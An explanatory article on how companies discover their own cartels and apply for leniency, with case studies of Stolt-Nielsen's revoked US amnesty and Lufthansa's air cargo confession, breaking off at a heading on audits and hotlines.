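# How companies discover their own cartels before applying for leniency

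## Leniency filings and who inside a firm knows

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices, share customers, rig bids or otherwise avoid competing. Many competition authorities offer leniency, which reduces or removes the penalty for a cartel member that confesses and cooperates. Full release is called immunity ("amnesty" in older American sources), and normally only the first firm to confess can get it. *Leniency in exchange for cartel confessions* (Jaspers 2019) cites a 2012 estimate that nearly 60 percent of the cartels detected in Europe were discovered through such confessions.

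The people who run a cartel hide it from customers and authorities, and sometimes from their own employer's lawyers, directors and owners. The firm can confess only after it discovers the cartel, which happens when someone outside the conspiracy with authority to act for the firm learns of it. If an accounts clerk notices an odd email and the general counsel reads it a week later, the discovery occurs when the general counsel reads it.

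### How an application runs

The process usually starts with a lawyer's enquiry, because it is not always obvious whether a suspicious file shows a cartel. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022) shows that the term covers much more than price-fixing. The Commission has also fined groups of buyers, firms that swapped trading positions and tried to influence benchmark interest rates, and firms that coordinated to hold back technical development. A lawyer can therefore discuss a case with the Commission's Leniency Officer without naming the client, the sector or the other participants.

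A lawyer who asks whether immunity is still available has to name the product and promise that the client will apply immediately if it is. A firm can also make a hypothetical application, in which it lists its evidence and gives the sector, geographic scope and rough duration of the cartel, but withholds all names until the Commission confirms that the evidence would be good enough.

The firm next seeks a marker, a place in the queue that an authority holds while the firm completes its internal investigation, in which the firm, usually through lawyers, searches its records and interviews staff. A firm needs little information to get one. The US Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, the chapter of its prosecutors' manual on criminal antitrust cases, requires the applicant to report that it has found some information pointing to a criminal violation, describe the general nature of the conduct,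 identify the industry or product, and say who it is. No other applicant can then get a marker for the same conspiracy. The Commission generally allows a month to finish the investigation, sometimes longer for international cartels, and can extend the period if the firm shows progress.

So the firm reserves its place, known as a marker, before it finds out what happened. In *Considering whether to apply for immunity/leniency*, the law firm Freshfields advises clients to decide about a marker within 48 hours of the facts emerging if possible, and much faster after a dawn raid, which is an unannounced inspection of company premises by a competition authority. In September 2026, the head of US criminal antitrust enforcement, Daniel Glad, also urged companies to seek a marker before they complete an internal investigation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up*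 (2026).

While the marker is valid, the firm's lawyers gather evidence. The European Commission grants immunity only if this evidence enables it to carry out targeted inspections or prove the infringement. Documents from the time generally carry more weight than later recollections. Notes of a cartel meeting are also stronger evidence than travel records, which show only that someone was in the city where it took place.

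The applicant must also keep its application secret. It must leave the cartel straight after applying, but the Commission may let it continue in a limited way if its sudden absence from meetings would tip off the other members before the inspections. The Commission has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from Deltafina, a member of an Italian raw tobacco cartel, for telling the other members about its application before the inspections.

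Immunity usually stays conditional until the case ends. In the United States, the applicant receives a conditional letter once it has supplied enough information, and normally receives a final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions have finished. In the EU, the Commission can withhold leniency in its final decision from a firm that broke the conditions.

### What first place is worth

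Suppose firms A and B ran a cartel together, and the Commission would fine each of them €100 million. A files first and pays nothing. B files the next day with useful evidence. As the first applicant for a reduction, B gets 30 to 50 percent off, so it pays between €50 million and €70 million, all of which it could have avoided by filing before A. (The next firm would get 20 to 30 percent off, and any later ones up to 20 percent.) If B had never applied, it would have paid the full €100 million based on A's evidence.

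On these numbers, A should confess, at least if it thinks B might. But immunity does not cover damages claims from customers, which complicates the decision. Jaspers, who interviewed Dutch competition lawyers, in-house counsel and cartel participants, describes such claims as the most important reason for growing caution about leniency. In one case, a Dutch court ordered the engineering company ABB to pay €68 million to a single claimant, TenneT.

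If each firm in the example must also pay €30 million in damages once the cartel comes to light, filing first costs A €30 million for certain. Staying silent costs it €130 million with probability *p*, where *p* is the chance that the cartel comes out some other way, including through B. Filing is therefore cheaper when *p* is above about 23 percent (130*p* > 30). The reduction for filing second makes it a little safer to wait. If A expects that it could still file second after being exposed, its loss falls to between €80 million and €100 million, and the threshold rises to between 30 and 38 percent.

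Leniency programmes work by influencing how likely each firm in a cartel thinks it is that the other will report first. Each firm knows that the other faces the same decision, so distrust alone can make applying seem worthwhile. But a firm can only weigh this risk if the person making the decision knows that the cartel exists.

### Who in the firm knows

The competition lawyers Stephan and Nikpay (2015) argue in *Leniency Decision-Making from a Corporate Perspective* that the decision to form a cartel does not generally come from the firm as a "rational monolith". The firm includes at least two parties with different interests. The conspirators know about the cartel, may owe their bonuses to it, and could lose their jobs or their liberty if it comes out. The owners would bear the fine but may not know they are exposed to it. Until they learn about the cartel, they cannot act on their interest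 in immunity.

How senior the conspirators are matters a great deal here, but the evidence is thin. The OECD background paper *Competition Compliance Programmes* (2021) cites a count by Lande and Connor of 151 individuals who faced prison sentences in US cartel cases between 1990 and 2008. Of these, 64 were company heads or senior managers and 77 were middle managers, including 35 in sales or marketing. Stephan studied a separate sample of 40 cartels and found that they mostly involved sales or marketing managers, and sometimes general management. Other writers cited by the OECD think senior management takes part in most cases.

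The prison figures are probably a somewhat misleading guide to who inside a firm knows about a cartel. US prosecutors give priority to high-level officers, which inflates the share of senior staff. When a firm wins leniency before any investigation has begun, its current employees avoid charges if they cooperate, so the figures tend to omit employees of firms that discovered their own cartel and confessed early.

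In the simplest case, only a handful of sales managers know about the cartel. Almost everyone above and beside them could discover it, including their boss, the legal department, the auditors and the board, but these people have no reason to look. Jaspers points out that departments fail to communicate and that executives can be unaware of what happens on the shop floor, and that these problems are worst in large groups with many subsidiaries. Some who do know may not see anything worth reporting. One executive in the American electrical equipment cartel described price-fixing as "Illegal? Yes, but not criminal."

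If a whole division is involved in a cartel, employees can't rely on reporting concerns to its head, who is part of the conspiracy. The firm then has to learn of the cartel from outside the division, through group lawyers, internal auditors, a hotline that bypasses local management, or an employee who moves to another unit and mentions how the old one did things.

If the chief executive takes part in a cartel, even the general counsel may report to a conspirator. For example, three French producers of supermarket sandwiches coordinated their offers for six years, and top management at all three ran the scheme from the beginning. Only the board, the chief executive's successor or a buyer of the company could both learn of such a cartel and act on it. A buyer has some incentive to report it because the US Department of Justice applies a presumption against prosecuting an acquirer that discloses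 the target's cartel before the deal closes and meets the leniency conditions. The OECD suggests reporting channels that let lower-level employees implicate senior managers without alerting them.

In a small firm whose owner runs both the business and the cartel, there may be nobody left to discover it. The textbook model of a single rational actor fits these firms best, because the person who knows about the cartel also pays the fine.

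A firm remains divided after it discovers a cartel. Its lawyers need the conspirators to explain the documents, and Stephan and Nikpay list securing employees' cooperation among the challenges of coming forward. Under the American rules, current employees who cooperate are protected from charges if the firm reported before an investigation began, but if it reported afterwards, prosecutors decide whether to protect them.

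An employee who discovers a cartel may also report it directly to the authorities instead of telling the firm. The US Antitrust Division now pays rewards to whistleblowers and announced the first, of $1 million, in January 2026. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad describes a second race to report, between insiders and their company, alongside the older race between companies. He expects it to matter most where competitors coordinate through shared pricing software. A handful of executives might know about a traditional cartel, whereas engineers, data scientists, product managers and account managers can all see some part of a software arrangement. More people could then report it, although each may know only a little.

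### Three dates that come in different orders

The end of a cartel, its discovery by someone outside the conspiracy, and the firm's leniency filing are three separate events. Time to filing is the interval from discovery to the firm's first approach to an authority. Application delay is the interval from the end of the cartel to the first leniency application. The timeline below shows these events for four imaginary firms, each the first in its own cartel to apply.

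| Firm | January 2017 | March 2020 | April 2020 | April 2021 | Time to filing | Application delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | | Discovery | Filing, then cartel ends | | 1 month | None |
| Q | Cartel ends | Discovery | Filing | | 1 month | 39 months |
| R | | Discovery | Cartel ends | Filing | 13 months | 12 months |
| S | Cartel ends | | Conspirators file | | No discovery | 39 months |

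Firms whose confessions end active cartels may be a minority, although they are the ones leniency programmes advertise. Jaspers reports Stephan and Nikpay's finding that 53 percent of 40 international cartels ended before anyone applied for leniency and only 6 percent ended afterwards. Cartels also collapse because markets change, managers leave or companies merge, and the files can then sit untouched for years.

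Q and S look identical if only the dates of the cartel and the application are known. But Q's management acted within a month of learning about the cartel, while the conspirators at S knew all along and waited more than three years. A long delay before applying is therefore weak evidence that management hesitated.

R's managers shut the cartel down but kept quiet about it and did not confess until a year later. Such a delay is dangerous in the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* (2022) announced that a company must now report promptly after discovering its wrongdoing. The date of discovery is therefore legally important, but it is hard to determine when a company counts as knowing, and the Stolt-Nielsen case needs separate treatment for that reason. The Department also requires the confession to be "truly a corporate act", so a manager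 who confesses alone does not secure leniency for the employer.

Discovery itself tends to need a push from somewhere, and five kinds recur:

- Compliance work, meaning the training, audits and reporting channels a firm maintains to prevent and detect lawbreaking, can bring an employee's habits to the attention of a lawyer who recognises them as illegal.
- New management arrives without a stake in the old arrangement and asks why the business runs as it does.
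- Internal investigations often begin with one loose thread, perhaps a memo or a complaint, and lead lawyers into files that nobody outside the conspiracy had read.
- Mergers give strangers a reason to examine the company, either in due diligence (a buyer's examination before the purchase) or when the two businesses combine afterwards.
- Raids in related markets prompt a firm's lawyers to check whether the staff who sold one product illegally, or their colleagues down the corridor, did the same with another.

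## Stolt-Nielsen: when a company counts as knowing

Stolt-Nielsen is a shipping group whose tankers carry chemicals, acids and edible oils. In January 2003 the US Department of Justice promised not to prosecute it for its part in a cartel, but withdrew the promise the following year. The department had never before tried to remove a company from its leniency programme. To decide whether the department could withdraw the promise, the courts had to work out when Stolt-Nielsen had discovered the cartel.

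The most detailed account comes from the trial judge in *United States v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A.* (Kauffman 2007), who heard witnesses for three weeks and then published 200 numbered findings of fact. The prosecutors disputed many of these findings, and on some points their version is hard to dismiss.

### A memo on the general counsel's desk

Tankers lose money when they sail with empty compartments, which makes owners wary of taking each other's customers. Savage (2005) explained why in an earlier civil ruling, *Stolt-Nielsen S.A. v. United States*. If Stolt-Nielsen won a contract from its Norwegian rival Odfjell, Odfjell would have space to fill and a reason to bid for one of Stolt-Nielsen's contracts. An owner who works this out alone and holds back is acting legally, and lawyers call this conscious parallelism. It becomes a crime when owners agree to hold back, though the two can look the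 same from outside.

In August 1998 Samuel Cooperman, who then ran Stolt-Nielsen's tanker business, met Odfjell executives in London, and they agreed that neither firm would compete for the other's customers on deep-sea routes. The firms exchanged lists of almost 150 customers, according to the prosecutors Hill, Norman and colleagues (2007) in *Government's Amended Proposed Findings of Fact*. Staff called the deal the "coop" or the "status quo". A third company, Jo Tankers of the Netherlands, had a looser arrangement with Stolt-Nielsen.

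Richard Wingfield took over the day-to-day running of the cartel in February 2001. He restricted contact with competitors to himself and a subordinate, Bjorn Jansen, and asked Jansen whether the arrangement was worth keeping. Jansen replied in a memo dated 10 April 2001. He compared competing with Odfjell to carrying on as before and concluded that "continued coop is preferable".

In January 2002 Paul O'Brien, the general counsel, found a copy of this memo that someone had left anonymously on his desk. O'Brien had worked at the company for more than ten years and was responsible for its compliance with antitrust law. In February he took his concerns to Cooperman, by then chairman of the tanker business, without knowing that Cooperman had helped set up the cartel.

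He resigned on 1 March. According to the prosecutors, he was dissatisfied with the response, and Cooperman told him as he was leaving that the company expected him not to disclose its confidential information.

### Nine months of compliance training

Stolt-Nielsen responded to O'Brien's warning by issuing a new antitrust handbook on 11 March 2002. Cooperman met the business directors one by one, and the company then held compulsory seminars in Greenwich, Houston, Rotterdam and Singapore, with a roll-call at the door. By the end of July, 134 employees had signed a certificate promising to follow the policy and confirming that they knew of no violations "existing at this time".

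That wording did not require anyone to say anything about the previous four years. The company did not commission an independent investigation or approach the authorities. The prosecutors also pointed out that the new handbook had the same prohibitions and penalties as the June 2000 one, which had been in force while the cartel was running.

In June O'Brien sued, alleging that the company's conduct had forced him out. Richard Fisher, a director of the parent company, obtained the complaint and asked for a discussion at the next board meeting. On 14 August the directors heard about the allegations from Cooperman, one of the people who had started the cartel. He told them that Stolt-Nielsen was not taking part in any ongoing antitrust violations, but he did not address past ones.

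It is unclear how much O'Brien's first complaint revealed. Kauffman found that it alleged continuing antitrust crimes. Hill, Norman and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Government's Post-Hearing Brief in Opposition to Defendants' Motions to Dismiss the Indictment* that it mentioned illegal activity only in general terms, and that O'Brien first named antitrust law in an amended complaint in November. If they are right, the company could reasonably have hoped over the summer that the cartel would stay secret.

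By November 2002, Cooperman had learned that a lawyer who claimed to have documents was encouraging Stolt-Nielsen's customers to sue. With the board's permission, he hired John Nannes, a former senior official of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They met on 22 November, the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported O'Brien's lawsuit.

The prosecutors treated the article as the trigger for the company's confession. But in the opinion he issued with his findings, *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al.*, Kauffman (2007) wrote that the company hired Nannes in mid-November, before the article. In both accounts, the company sought amnesty only once exposure was close, about ten months after O'Brien read the memo.

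### Amnesty given and taken back

Nannes called the Antitrust Division within two days of the article. The Division had just opened an investigation because of the article, but no other tanker company had asked for amnesty. At a meeting on 4 December, James Griffin, the official in charge, warned that Stolt-Nielsen would not qualify if it had fired O'Brien for exposing violations, or if its withdrawal from the cartel turned out to be "a head fake". Nannes replied that O'Brien had left voluntarily and that the company had acted on his warning.

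The company had put off a proper investigation since February, and Nannes began one only after it received its marker on 17 December. He interviewed 18 to 20 employees. Wingfield handed over his journals and several customer lists. He later found the most damaging document, a 1998 list showing how the firms had divided their customers, behind a piece of furniture in his office. Nannes presented his evidence on 8 January 2003, about three weeks after he began the investigation.

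The two sides signed a conditional agreement on 15 January. The department promised not to prosecute Stolt-Nielsen for anything it had done in the cartel before that date. In return, the company agreed to cooperate fully and stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action to terminate its part" in the conduct once it discovered it.

This helped the department considerably. Stolt-Nielsen gave it about 25,000 pages of documents by early April. Odfjell pleaded guilty and paid $42.5 million, Jo Tankers paid $19.5 million, and three of their executives went to prison for three or four months each.

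But in April 2003, a Jo Tankers manager named Hugo Finlay told prosecutors that Stolt-Nielsen had kept colluding until November 2002. The department suspended the agreement, and Wingfield was arrested in June. Jansen, who had first said that the cartel ended in March 2002, hired his own lawyer and changed his story. The department revoked the agreement on 2 March 2004.

Stolt-Nielsen sued, and in January 2005 Judge Savage barred the department from prosecuting it. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2006 because judges may not stop prosecutors from seeking an indictment. The court said the company could still raise the leniency agreement as a defence after an indictment, and told the next judge to establish when the company had discovered the cartel and what it did then. A grand jury indicted Stolt-Nielsen, Cooperman and Wingfield that September. Judge Kauffman dismissed the indictment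 on 29 November 2007.

### Did O'Brien discover the cartel?

The date mattered because the company's duty to stop colluding began when it discovered the cartel. If O'Brien discovered it in early 2002, any collusion that autumn would break the company's promise. If the company discovered it only later, when Nannes saw the customer lists, collusion that autumn would not break the promise.

The prosecutors' reply suggests that the defendants argued discovery required nearly conclusive evidence. Their best evidence was Nannes, a former senior antitrust official. When he read the same memo in November, he could not tell whether Jansen was describing an illegal agreement or lawful parallel conduct, and on 4 December he still could not confirm that the company had broken the law. Savage had found that Nannes took the memo as evidence of conscious parallelism.

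Hill and colleagues relied on a definition the department had published in 1998, under which a company generally discovers a violation when its board or its counsel, inside or outside, is first informed of the conduct. The definition sets no standard of proof. They added that O'Brien was much better placed than Nannes to understand the memo because he knew the industry and the company's abbreviations. He also knew every written agreement the company had with competitors, so he could see that this was not one of them.

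Cooperman had also told Nannes that O'Brien complained of an "express agreement" with Odfjell to allocate customers. Jansen testified that Cooperman called him stupid for writing the memo and Wingfield stupid for requesting it, an odd reaction if the memo was innocent market analysis.

The government won on this point. Kauffman held that O'Brien's finding the memo in January and reporting it to Cooperman in February "constituted 'discovery'", citing the 1998 definition. This seems right, because if discovery required proof, a company could delay discovery for as long as it liked by not investigating.

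Kauffman counted the two events together, so his ruling leaves open whether a company has discovered a cartel if its general counsel reads such a memo and tells nobody. The 1998 wording suggests that it has.

### Did the cartel stop?

On 26 March 2002 Wingfield met executives of Odfjell and Jo Tankers at an industry conference in San Antonio. He testified that he told them about the new policy and said the arrangement was over. But witnesses from both companies testified that he blamed the new policy on trouble with a former employee, promised business as usual and asked them to be more careful.

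Hill and colleagues argued that it made sense for Stolt-Nielsen to stay in the cartel. The cartel was profitable, and the executives believed that attorney-client privilege prevented O'Brien from talking. If Stolt-Nielsen had simply quit, Odfjell or Jo Tankers might have confessed to the authorities first.

They also had documents. On 17 June 2002 Wingfield wrote "58/62" in his journal, next to a note about price guidance for SK, a Korean customer of Stolt-Nielsen. The next day an Odfjell executive, Erik Nilsen, emailed a subordinate the same two numbers and told him to bid above them. Nilsen testified that the request had come from Stolt-Nielsen.

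The defence had evidence of real competition. Stolt-Nielsen bid aggressively for the business of Sasol, a customer allocated to Odfjell, and Odfjell executives repeatedly rang Wingfield to demand that he withdraw. His journal for the day of the calls includes the words "told him won't discuss". Prosecutors said Wingfield had leaked his prices to Odfjell, which kept the contract. But Sasol had given Odfjell a chance to revise its offer, and Odfjell cut its bid by more than 7 percent, not the 2 to 3 percent its own witness had described. Stolt-Nielsen's employees called the new policy a "tornado", and two of them said collusion could not have continued without their knowledge.

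Kauffman found no credible evidence that the company took part in the cartel after March 2002. He gave little weight to the witnesses from Odfjell and Jo Tankers, who were all testifying in return for immunity or a lighter sentence, and against the company that had turned them in. Several had contradicted themselves. Finlay, whose account had led to the suspension, had once sworn that he knew of no conspiracy during years when he was taking part in one. Hendrikus van Westenbrugge of Jo Tankers had gone to prison because of Stolt-Nielsen's confession, but he still denied the prosecutors' allegation that the two firms had traded contracts in autumn 2002.

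There is still room for doubt. Kauffman's opinion described Nilsen's testimony as the only evidence of collusion over SK, but he did not address the matching numbers in the journal and the email, either there or in his findings. Two of the contracts he listed as won from Odfjell ran from the US Gulf to Mexico, a regional route outside the main agreement. The prosecutors said that route had been covered by a quarrelsome side deal since 2000. But he also found that Odfjell had taken a Europe-to-Asia contract with the chemical company Rhodia from Stolt-Nielsen, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' claim that no allocated deep-sea contract changed hands.

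The department did not appeal. Scott Hammond, its deputy assistant attorney general, told Vascott that an appeals court was unlikely to overturn a judge's view of which witnesses to believe (*Scott Hammond on Stolt-Nielsen*).

### Why the government won on discovery and lost the case

The prosecutors had to prove that Stolt-Nielsen broke the agreement, and an early discovery date helped them only if the collusion had continued after it. Once Kauffman rejected their witnesses, the date no longer mattered much. He also held that "prompt" required quick and diligent steps but did not require the company to end all collusion immediately.

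The agreement also weakened the department's case. The department had drafted it, so the judge resolved ambiguities in the company's favour. It contained no date of discovery, although Griffin had written one into an agreement in another case. It also promised protection for everything before 15 January 2003. Nannes had never told the department that the conduct ended in March 2002, but nobody had asked him.

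Kauffman also held that the department could not revoke the agreement over facts it knew when it signed. It already knew then that the company had neither commissioned an independent investigation nor reported anything in early 2002. He thought it unfair that the department had used Stolt-Nielsen's evidence to convict its rivals and then used the rivals' testimony against Stolt-Nielsen, without interviewing Cooperman or Wingfield.

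In his interview with Vascott, Hammond was angriest about the company's behaviour in 2002. It had let a founder of the cartel run the internal inquiry and had disciplined nobody. By its own account, it had sent the manager who ran the cartel to announce the withdrawal to his fellow conspirators, with no lawyer present. These complaints are reasonable, but none described a breach of the leniency conditions. A commentary published by JD Supra notes that the policy in force from 1993 to April 2022 required a company to leave a cartel promptly after discovering it, but not to report it promptly. A firm could leave, say nothing for nine months and still qualify, as long as it had in fact left and nobody else had confessed first.

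### The rule since April 2022

On 4 April 2022 the department added the missing requirement that applicants report promptly. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy, Highlighting Prompt Reporting Requirement* (2022) quotes the accompanying guidance, under which a company discovers the conduct when an "authoritative representative of the applicant for legal matters" is first informed of it. The department names the board, counsel (inside or outside) and a compliance officer as such representatives. The 1998 definition did not include the compliance officer.

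The guidance gives no number of days. The department looks at the facts of the case and at the size and complexity of the company, and the company has to prove that it was prompt. Two kinds of applicant are ruled out expressly:

- a company whose board, counsel or compliance officer learns of potential illegal activity and refrains from investigating further
- a company that confirms its involvement and reports only after learning that the department has opened an investigation

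The legal definition of discovery is slightly narrower than the ordinary one. If a newly hired sales director came across a cartel, the company would not legally count as having discovered it until the director told a lawyer, a compliance officer or the board, even though the director is outside the conspiracy and may have wide authority.

The rule appears to be unchanged at the end of 2026. The department adopted a general policy on voluntary disclosure of corporate crime, but Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Increases Certainty for Companies Disclosing Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that it excludes antitrust violations, which stay under the separate leniency policy. In July, PYMNTS's *Race to Report* (2026) also treated the leniency policy as still in force. The main change is that whistleblower rewards have added pressure on companies. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's Revised Antitrust Corporate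 Compliance Guidance*, employees who report internally first stay eligible for a reward if they approach the department within 120 days, so if a company takes longer than that to decide whether to apply for leniency, its employees may report first.

### O'Brien's ten months under the new rule

Suppose that the same events happened today. The answer depends heavily on whose knowledge counts, as the dates show.

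| Possible moment of discovery | Date | Time until Nannes's first call in November 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperman helps form the cartel | August 1998 | More than four years |
| O'Brien reads the memo | January 2002 | About ten months |
| O'Brien tells Cooperman | February 2002 | About nine months |
| The parent company's board discusses the lawsuit | August 2002 | About three months |
| Nannes obtains the customer lists | December 2002 or January 2003 | None, as the call came first |

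Cooperman's knowledge in 1998 presumably does not count as the company's, even though he later chaired the tanker business. If a guilty executive's knowledge started the clock, no company with a conspirator at the top could report promptly. Under the current guidance, the clock starts in the second row, because O'Brien was inside counsel and the memo informed him of the conduct. The company could not restart it by pointing to the later board meeting or to Nannes's doubts.

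The company would then have to show that ten months was prompt. O'Brien needed to make sense of a document with no covering note, and a week or two of reading files would probably have been acceptable. But after he told Cooperman in February that there was an express agreement with Odfjell, the company had much more than it needed for a marker. An argument that the job was large and complex would also be weak, because Nannes finished the main part of it in three weeks.

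The bar on companies that refrain from investigating probably applies as well. Cooperman wrote a report in February 2002 on interviews with Jansen and others, which the company could present as an investigation. But by the prosecutors' account, three of the people he listed as interviewed testified that he had never asked them about collusion. The bar on companies that wait for an official investigation is less certain to apply. Nannes learned of the department's investigation only when he called to ask about amnesty, and Cooperman may have hired him before the newspaper article appeared.

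So Stolt-Nielsen would very likely fail today, and the department would not have to prove that the cartel continued after March 2002. Most of the three weeks of testimony about San Antonio, Sasol and SK would have been unnecessary. Under the new rule, the two sides would argue about when a lawyer received a document and when the company called the department, rather than about what conspirators told each other in hotel bars, which is very hard to establish.

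### Is the rule too strict?

Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division in 2022, justified the change on moral grounds, arguing that a firm that learns of its own crime and then "sits on its hands" has no claim to leniency. The earlier example of two firms can illustrate another argument, based on incentives. In that example, a firm pays €30 million in damages if it confesses first, and €130 million in fines and damages if the cartel comes out some other way, which happens with probability *p*.

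Under the old American rule, a firm that waited might still be the first to apply after the cartel became public, as Stolt-Nielsen was. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting costs *p* × (130 − 100*q*) on average, and confessing immediately is cheaper only if *p* is greater than 30 / (130 − 100*q*). This threshold is 23 percent when *q* is zero, 37.5 percent when *q* is one half, and 75 percent when *q* is 0.9. A firm certain of being first after exposure would have no financial reason to confess beforehand. The promptness rule is meant to reduce *q* to zero for any firm that already knows about its cartel.

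Lawyers for companies were less pleased. Morrison Foerster's *Race to Self-Report* (2022) warned that the changes could make it harder to qualify, but added that they matched what applicants had already been seeing in practice. Paul, Weiss thought the rule might leave time for only a very brief internal investigation. The worry is that a company whose general counsel wants to be sure before accusing colleagues of a crime will lose amnesty to one that reports hastily.

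The marker system solves most of this problem by letting a company report a suspicion first and investigate afterwards. Hammond told Vascott that he wanted companies to come in at the "first whiff" of a cartel. Stolt-Nielsen's investigation went quickly partly because the marker came first. Wingfield and Cooperman understood from Nannes that the programme would protect them from prosecution, and Wingfield handed over the evidence. A general counsel who investigates in secret for six months cannot offer such protection and may well learn less.

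Asking early, however, can draw a prosecutor's attention to a company whose suspicion turns out to be wrong. Nannes could sound out the department before naming his client, but another commentary on JD Supra reports that the 2022 guidance appears to have ended anonymous markers. The risk is a real deterrent in an industry like parcel tankers, where lawful parallel conduct is common.

A second worry is that, if telling a lawyer starts the clock, a manager who suspects a cartel may try to fix the problem quietly without telling the lawyers. Some managers probably do think this way, but there are no figures on how many. Those who want to hide a cartel would have avoided the legal department under the old rule too. The rule helps employees who want the cartel exposed, like whoever left the memo for O'Brien, because the general counsel can no longer safely ignore such a document.

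The rule strongly encourages a company to report in the first weeks, but it does most harm after the company has missed its chance at amnesty, when it discourages reporting almost as strongly. In the example, such a company pays €130 million if it confesses and €130 million with probability *p* if it stays silent, so silence costs less on average unless exposure is certain. Even if prosecutors took 30 percent off the fine for a late confession, the company would pay €100 million, and confessing would cost less than silence only if *p* were above about 77 percent.

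After the Stolt-Nielsen ruling, Hammond was asked in effect about such companies, and replied that they were "not our applicant pool". He may be right, but the people running a company change, and successors inherit the delay because it is counted from the earliest date when any of the company's lawyers, directors or compliance officers knew. According to Hill and colleagues, Alan Winsor, who followed O'Brien as Stolt-Nielsen's in-house counsel, had received Cooperman's report on the memo by mid-May 2002. Under today's rule, the company would already have delayed for four months, and a lawyer in Winsor's position who wanted to confess could no longer have promised the board that it would get amnesty.

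## Lufthansa: discovery through a compliance programme

Lufthansa, the German airline, discovered its cartel through its compliance programme, whereas Stolt-Nielsen's compliance training came after the general counsel had read the memo. Lufthansa then confessed while the cartel was still running. Bergman and Sokol's *The Air Cargo Cartel* (2015), the source for this account, draws on interviews with Lufthansa's legal team and presents the case as an example of an effective programme. Measured by fines, it was the largest international cartel discovered up to that time.

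### How airlines fixed a surcharge

Turner (2023) explains in *The Impact of Cartel Dissolution on Prices* that air cargo prices had two main parts in these years. Local airline offices negotiated a base rate with freight forwarders, the middlemen who buy space on flights and resell it. Senior executives set a fuel surcharge per kilogram, which was added to the base rate. The airlines colluded on the surcharge but not on the base rate.

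In 1997 the airlines' trade association, IATA, openly adopted a formula that tied the surcharge to an index of jet fuel prices. The US Department of Transportation rejected it on antitrust grounds in March 2000, and IATA took the index off its website and urged airlines not to use it. Many airlines then developed very similar indexes of their own, and others followed the one Lufthansa published. Under Lufthansa's version, the surcharge rose from 5 to 10 cents once the index had stayed above 135 for two weeks, and fell back only after two weeks below 120.

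The illegal part was the private contact between airlines, since a published formula is not in itself an agreement. As the index neared a trigger point, the airlines rang each other to confirm that rivals would move too and to settle who would go first. One executive, whom the European Commission did not name, had about 40 calls with each of four competitors between early 2003 and the end of 2005, or roughly one call a week in total.

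Many airline employees must have known something about the cartel. The EU General Court's judgment in *Latam Airlines Group SA and Lan Cargo SA v European Commission* (2022) summarises the Commission's findings that, at a number of airlines, senior head-office managers either took part in the contacts between competitors or received regular reports of them, and that local staff had frequent contacts of their own. Some may not have thought they were doing anything very wrong. Airlines had set rates together before deregulation, which the EU completed only in 1993, and their executives were used to discussing prices with competitors.

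### What is known about the discovery

Lufthansa and two subsidiaries, Lufthansa Cargo and Swiss, applied to the Commission for immunity on 7 December 2005. Lufthansa also filed secretly in the other major jurisdictions around the same time. The dawn raids took place on 14 February 2006, and Lufthansa did not announce its role until September.

The weeks before 7 December are much less clear. Turner draws on Bergman and Sokol for the secret filings and the later announcement, and Jaspers draws on them for what the case cost Lufthansa. The General Court's account of the procedure begins with the application. FlightGlobal quoted Lufthansa as saying that it had applied for leniency and received conditional immunity. None of these accounts identifies the training session or document review that exposed the cartel, the employee who spoke up, the lawyer who judged the contacts unlawful or the person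 who decided to report them. The parent company applied with its subsidiaries, so the decision presumably came from the top of the group. By 2015 Lufthansa Group was using automated systems to make sure that employees took the web-based courses relevant to them, but that doesn't show what it was doing ten years earlier.

Lufthansa's surcharge was due to rise under its index on 10 October 2005, but the airline postponed the increase because Air France-KLM would not commit to following it. This suggests that Lufthansa's lawyers did not yet know about the cartel. If so, the airline took no more than about eight weeks from discovery to filing, compared with ten months for Stolt-Nielsen. But the lawyers may already have known and not yet stopped the cargo managers, in which case the delay was longer.

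Some caution is also due about the credit the programme receives, because Lufthansa's lawyers had an obvious interest in saying that compliance had worked. In *Policing the Firm* (2014), Sokol had earlier used the same cartel to make nearly the opposite point, describing it as a case in which in-house lawyers and compliance officers failed to notice a conspiracy for ten years.

Both accounts can be true. The airlines' contacts over the surcharge began in late 1999 or early 2000, so Lufthansa's programme (if it existed throughout) missed them for nearly six years and then found them. Sokol also suggests in a footnote that detection might mean not only finding a cartel but also having people in the firm who care enough to act and have the power to. At other airlines, employees told their superiors that competitors would match a surcharge, and the superiors did not report it.

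Lufthansa found the cartel first and avoided government fines in the major jurisdictions. It still faced 20 class actions in the United States within two days of the raids. It later settled these for $85 million, and according to Jaspers it paid outside lawyers an average of $12 million a year from 2005 to 2009. The US settlement and legal fees came to about $145 million, before any settlements elsewhere.

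### Training

Compliance training is meant to stop people from breaking the law, and companies discover cartels through it largely by accident. When a lawyer describes an illegal conversation to sales managers, one of them may realise that it sounds like a call they made last week. If that manager asks the lawyer about it, the company learns of the cartel.

Compliance training can lead to discovery in this way only if employees did not already know that their conduct was illegal. *Hear no Evil, See no Evil* (Stephan, 2009), though sceptical of compliance programmes in general, reports an American Bar Association warning that an employee may understand that price-fixing is illegal without realising that coordinating surcharges or discounts can amount to the same thing. Such a misunderstanding would fit what happened at Lufthansa, but so would several other explanations.

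Training can also help someone who does know and wants a way out, because a manager who has never heard of immunity has little reason to tell the legal department. A 2018 survey for the UK's competition authority, summarised by the OECD, asked senior people with sales responsibility about competition law. More than half did not know that reporting a cartel could bring immunity, and only 6 percent had received any training in the previous year.

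Training has no obvious effect on a manager who understands the law and breaks it anyway. The British bus companies Arriva and FirstGroup agreed to share markets in clear disregard of very recent training, introduced to comply with the new Competition Act. Stolt-Nielsen collected 134 signed certificates without learning anything about its past cartel. In a 2013–2014 survey of German, Austrian and Swiss firms, also in the OECD's paper, about half of the past offenders that now had compliance programmes were already training staff when they last broke the law. Most of the firms surveyed still did little beyond training.

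### Audits and hotlines

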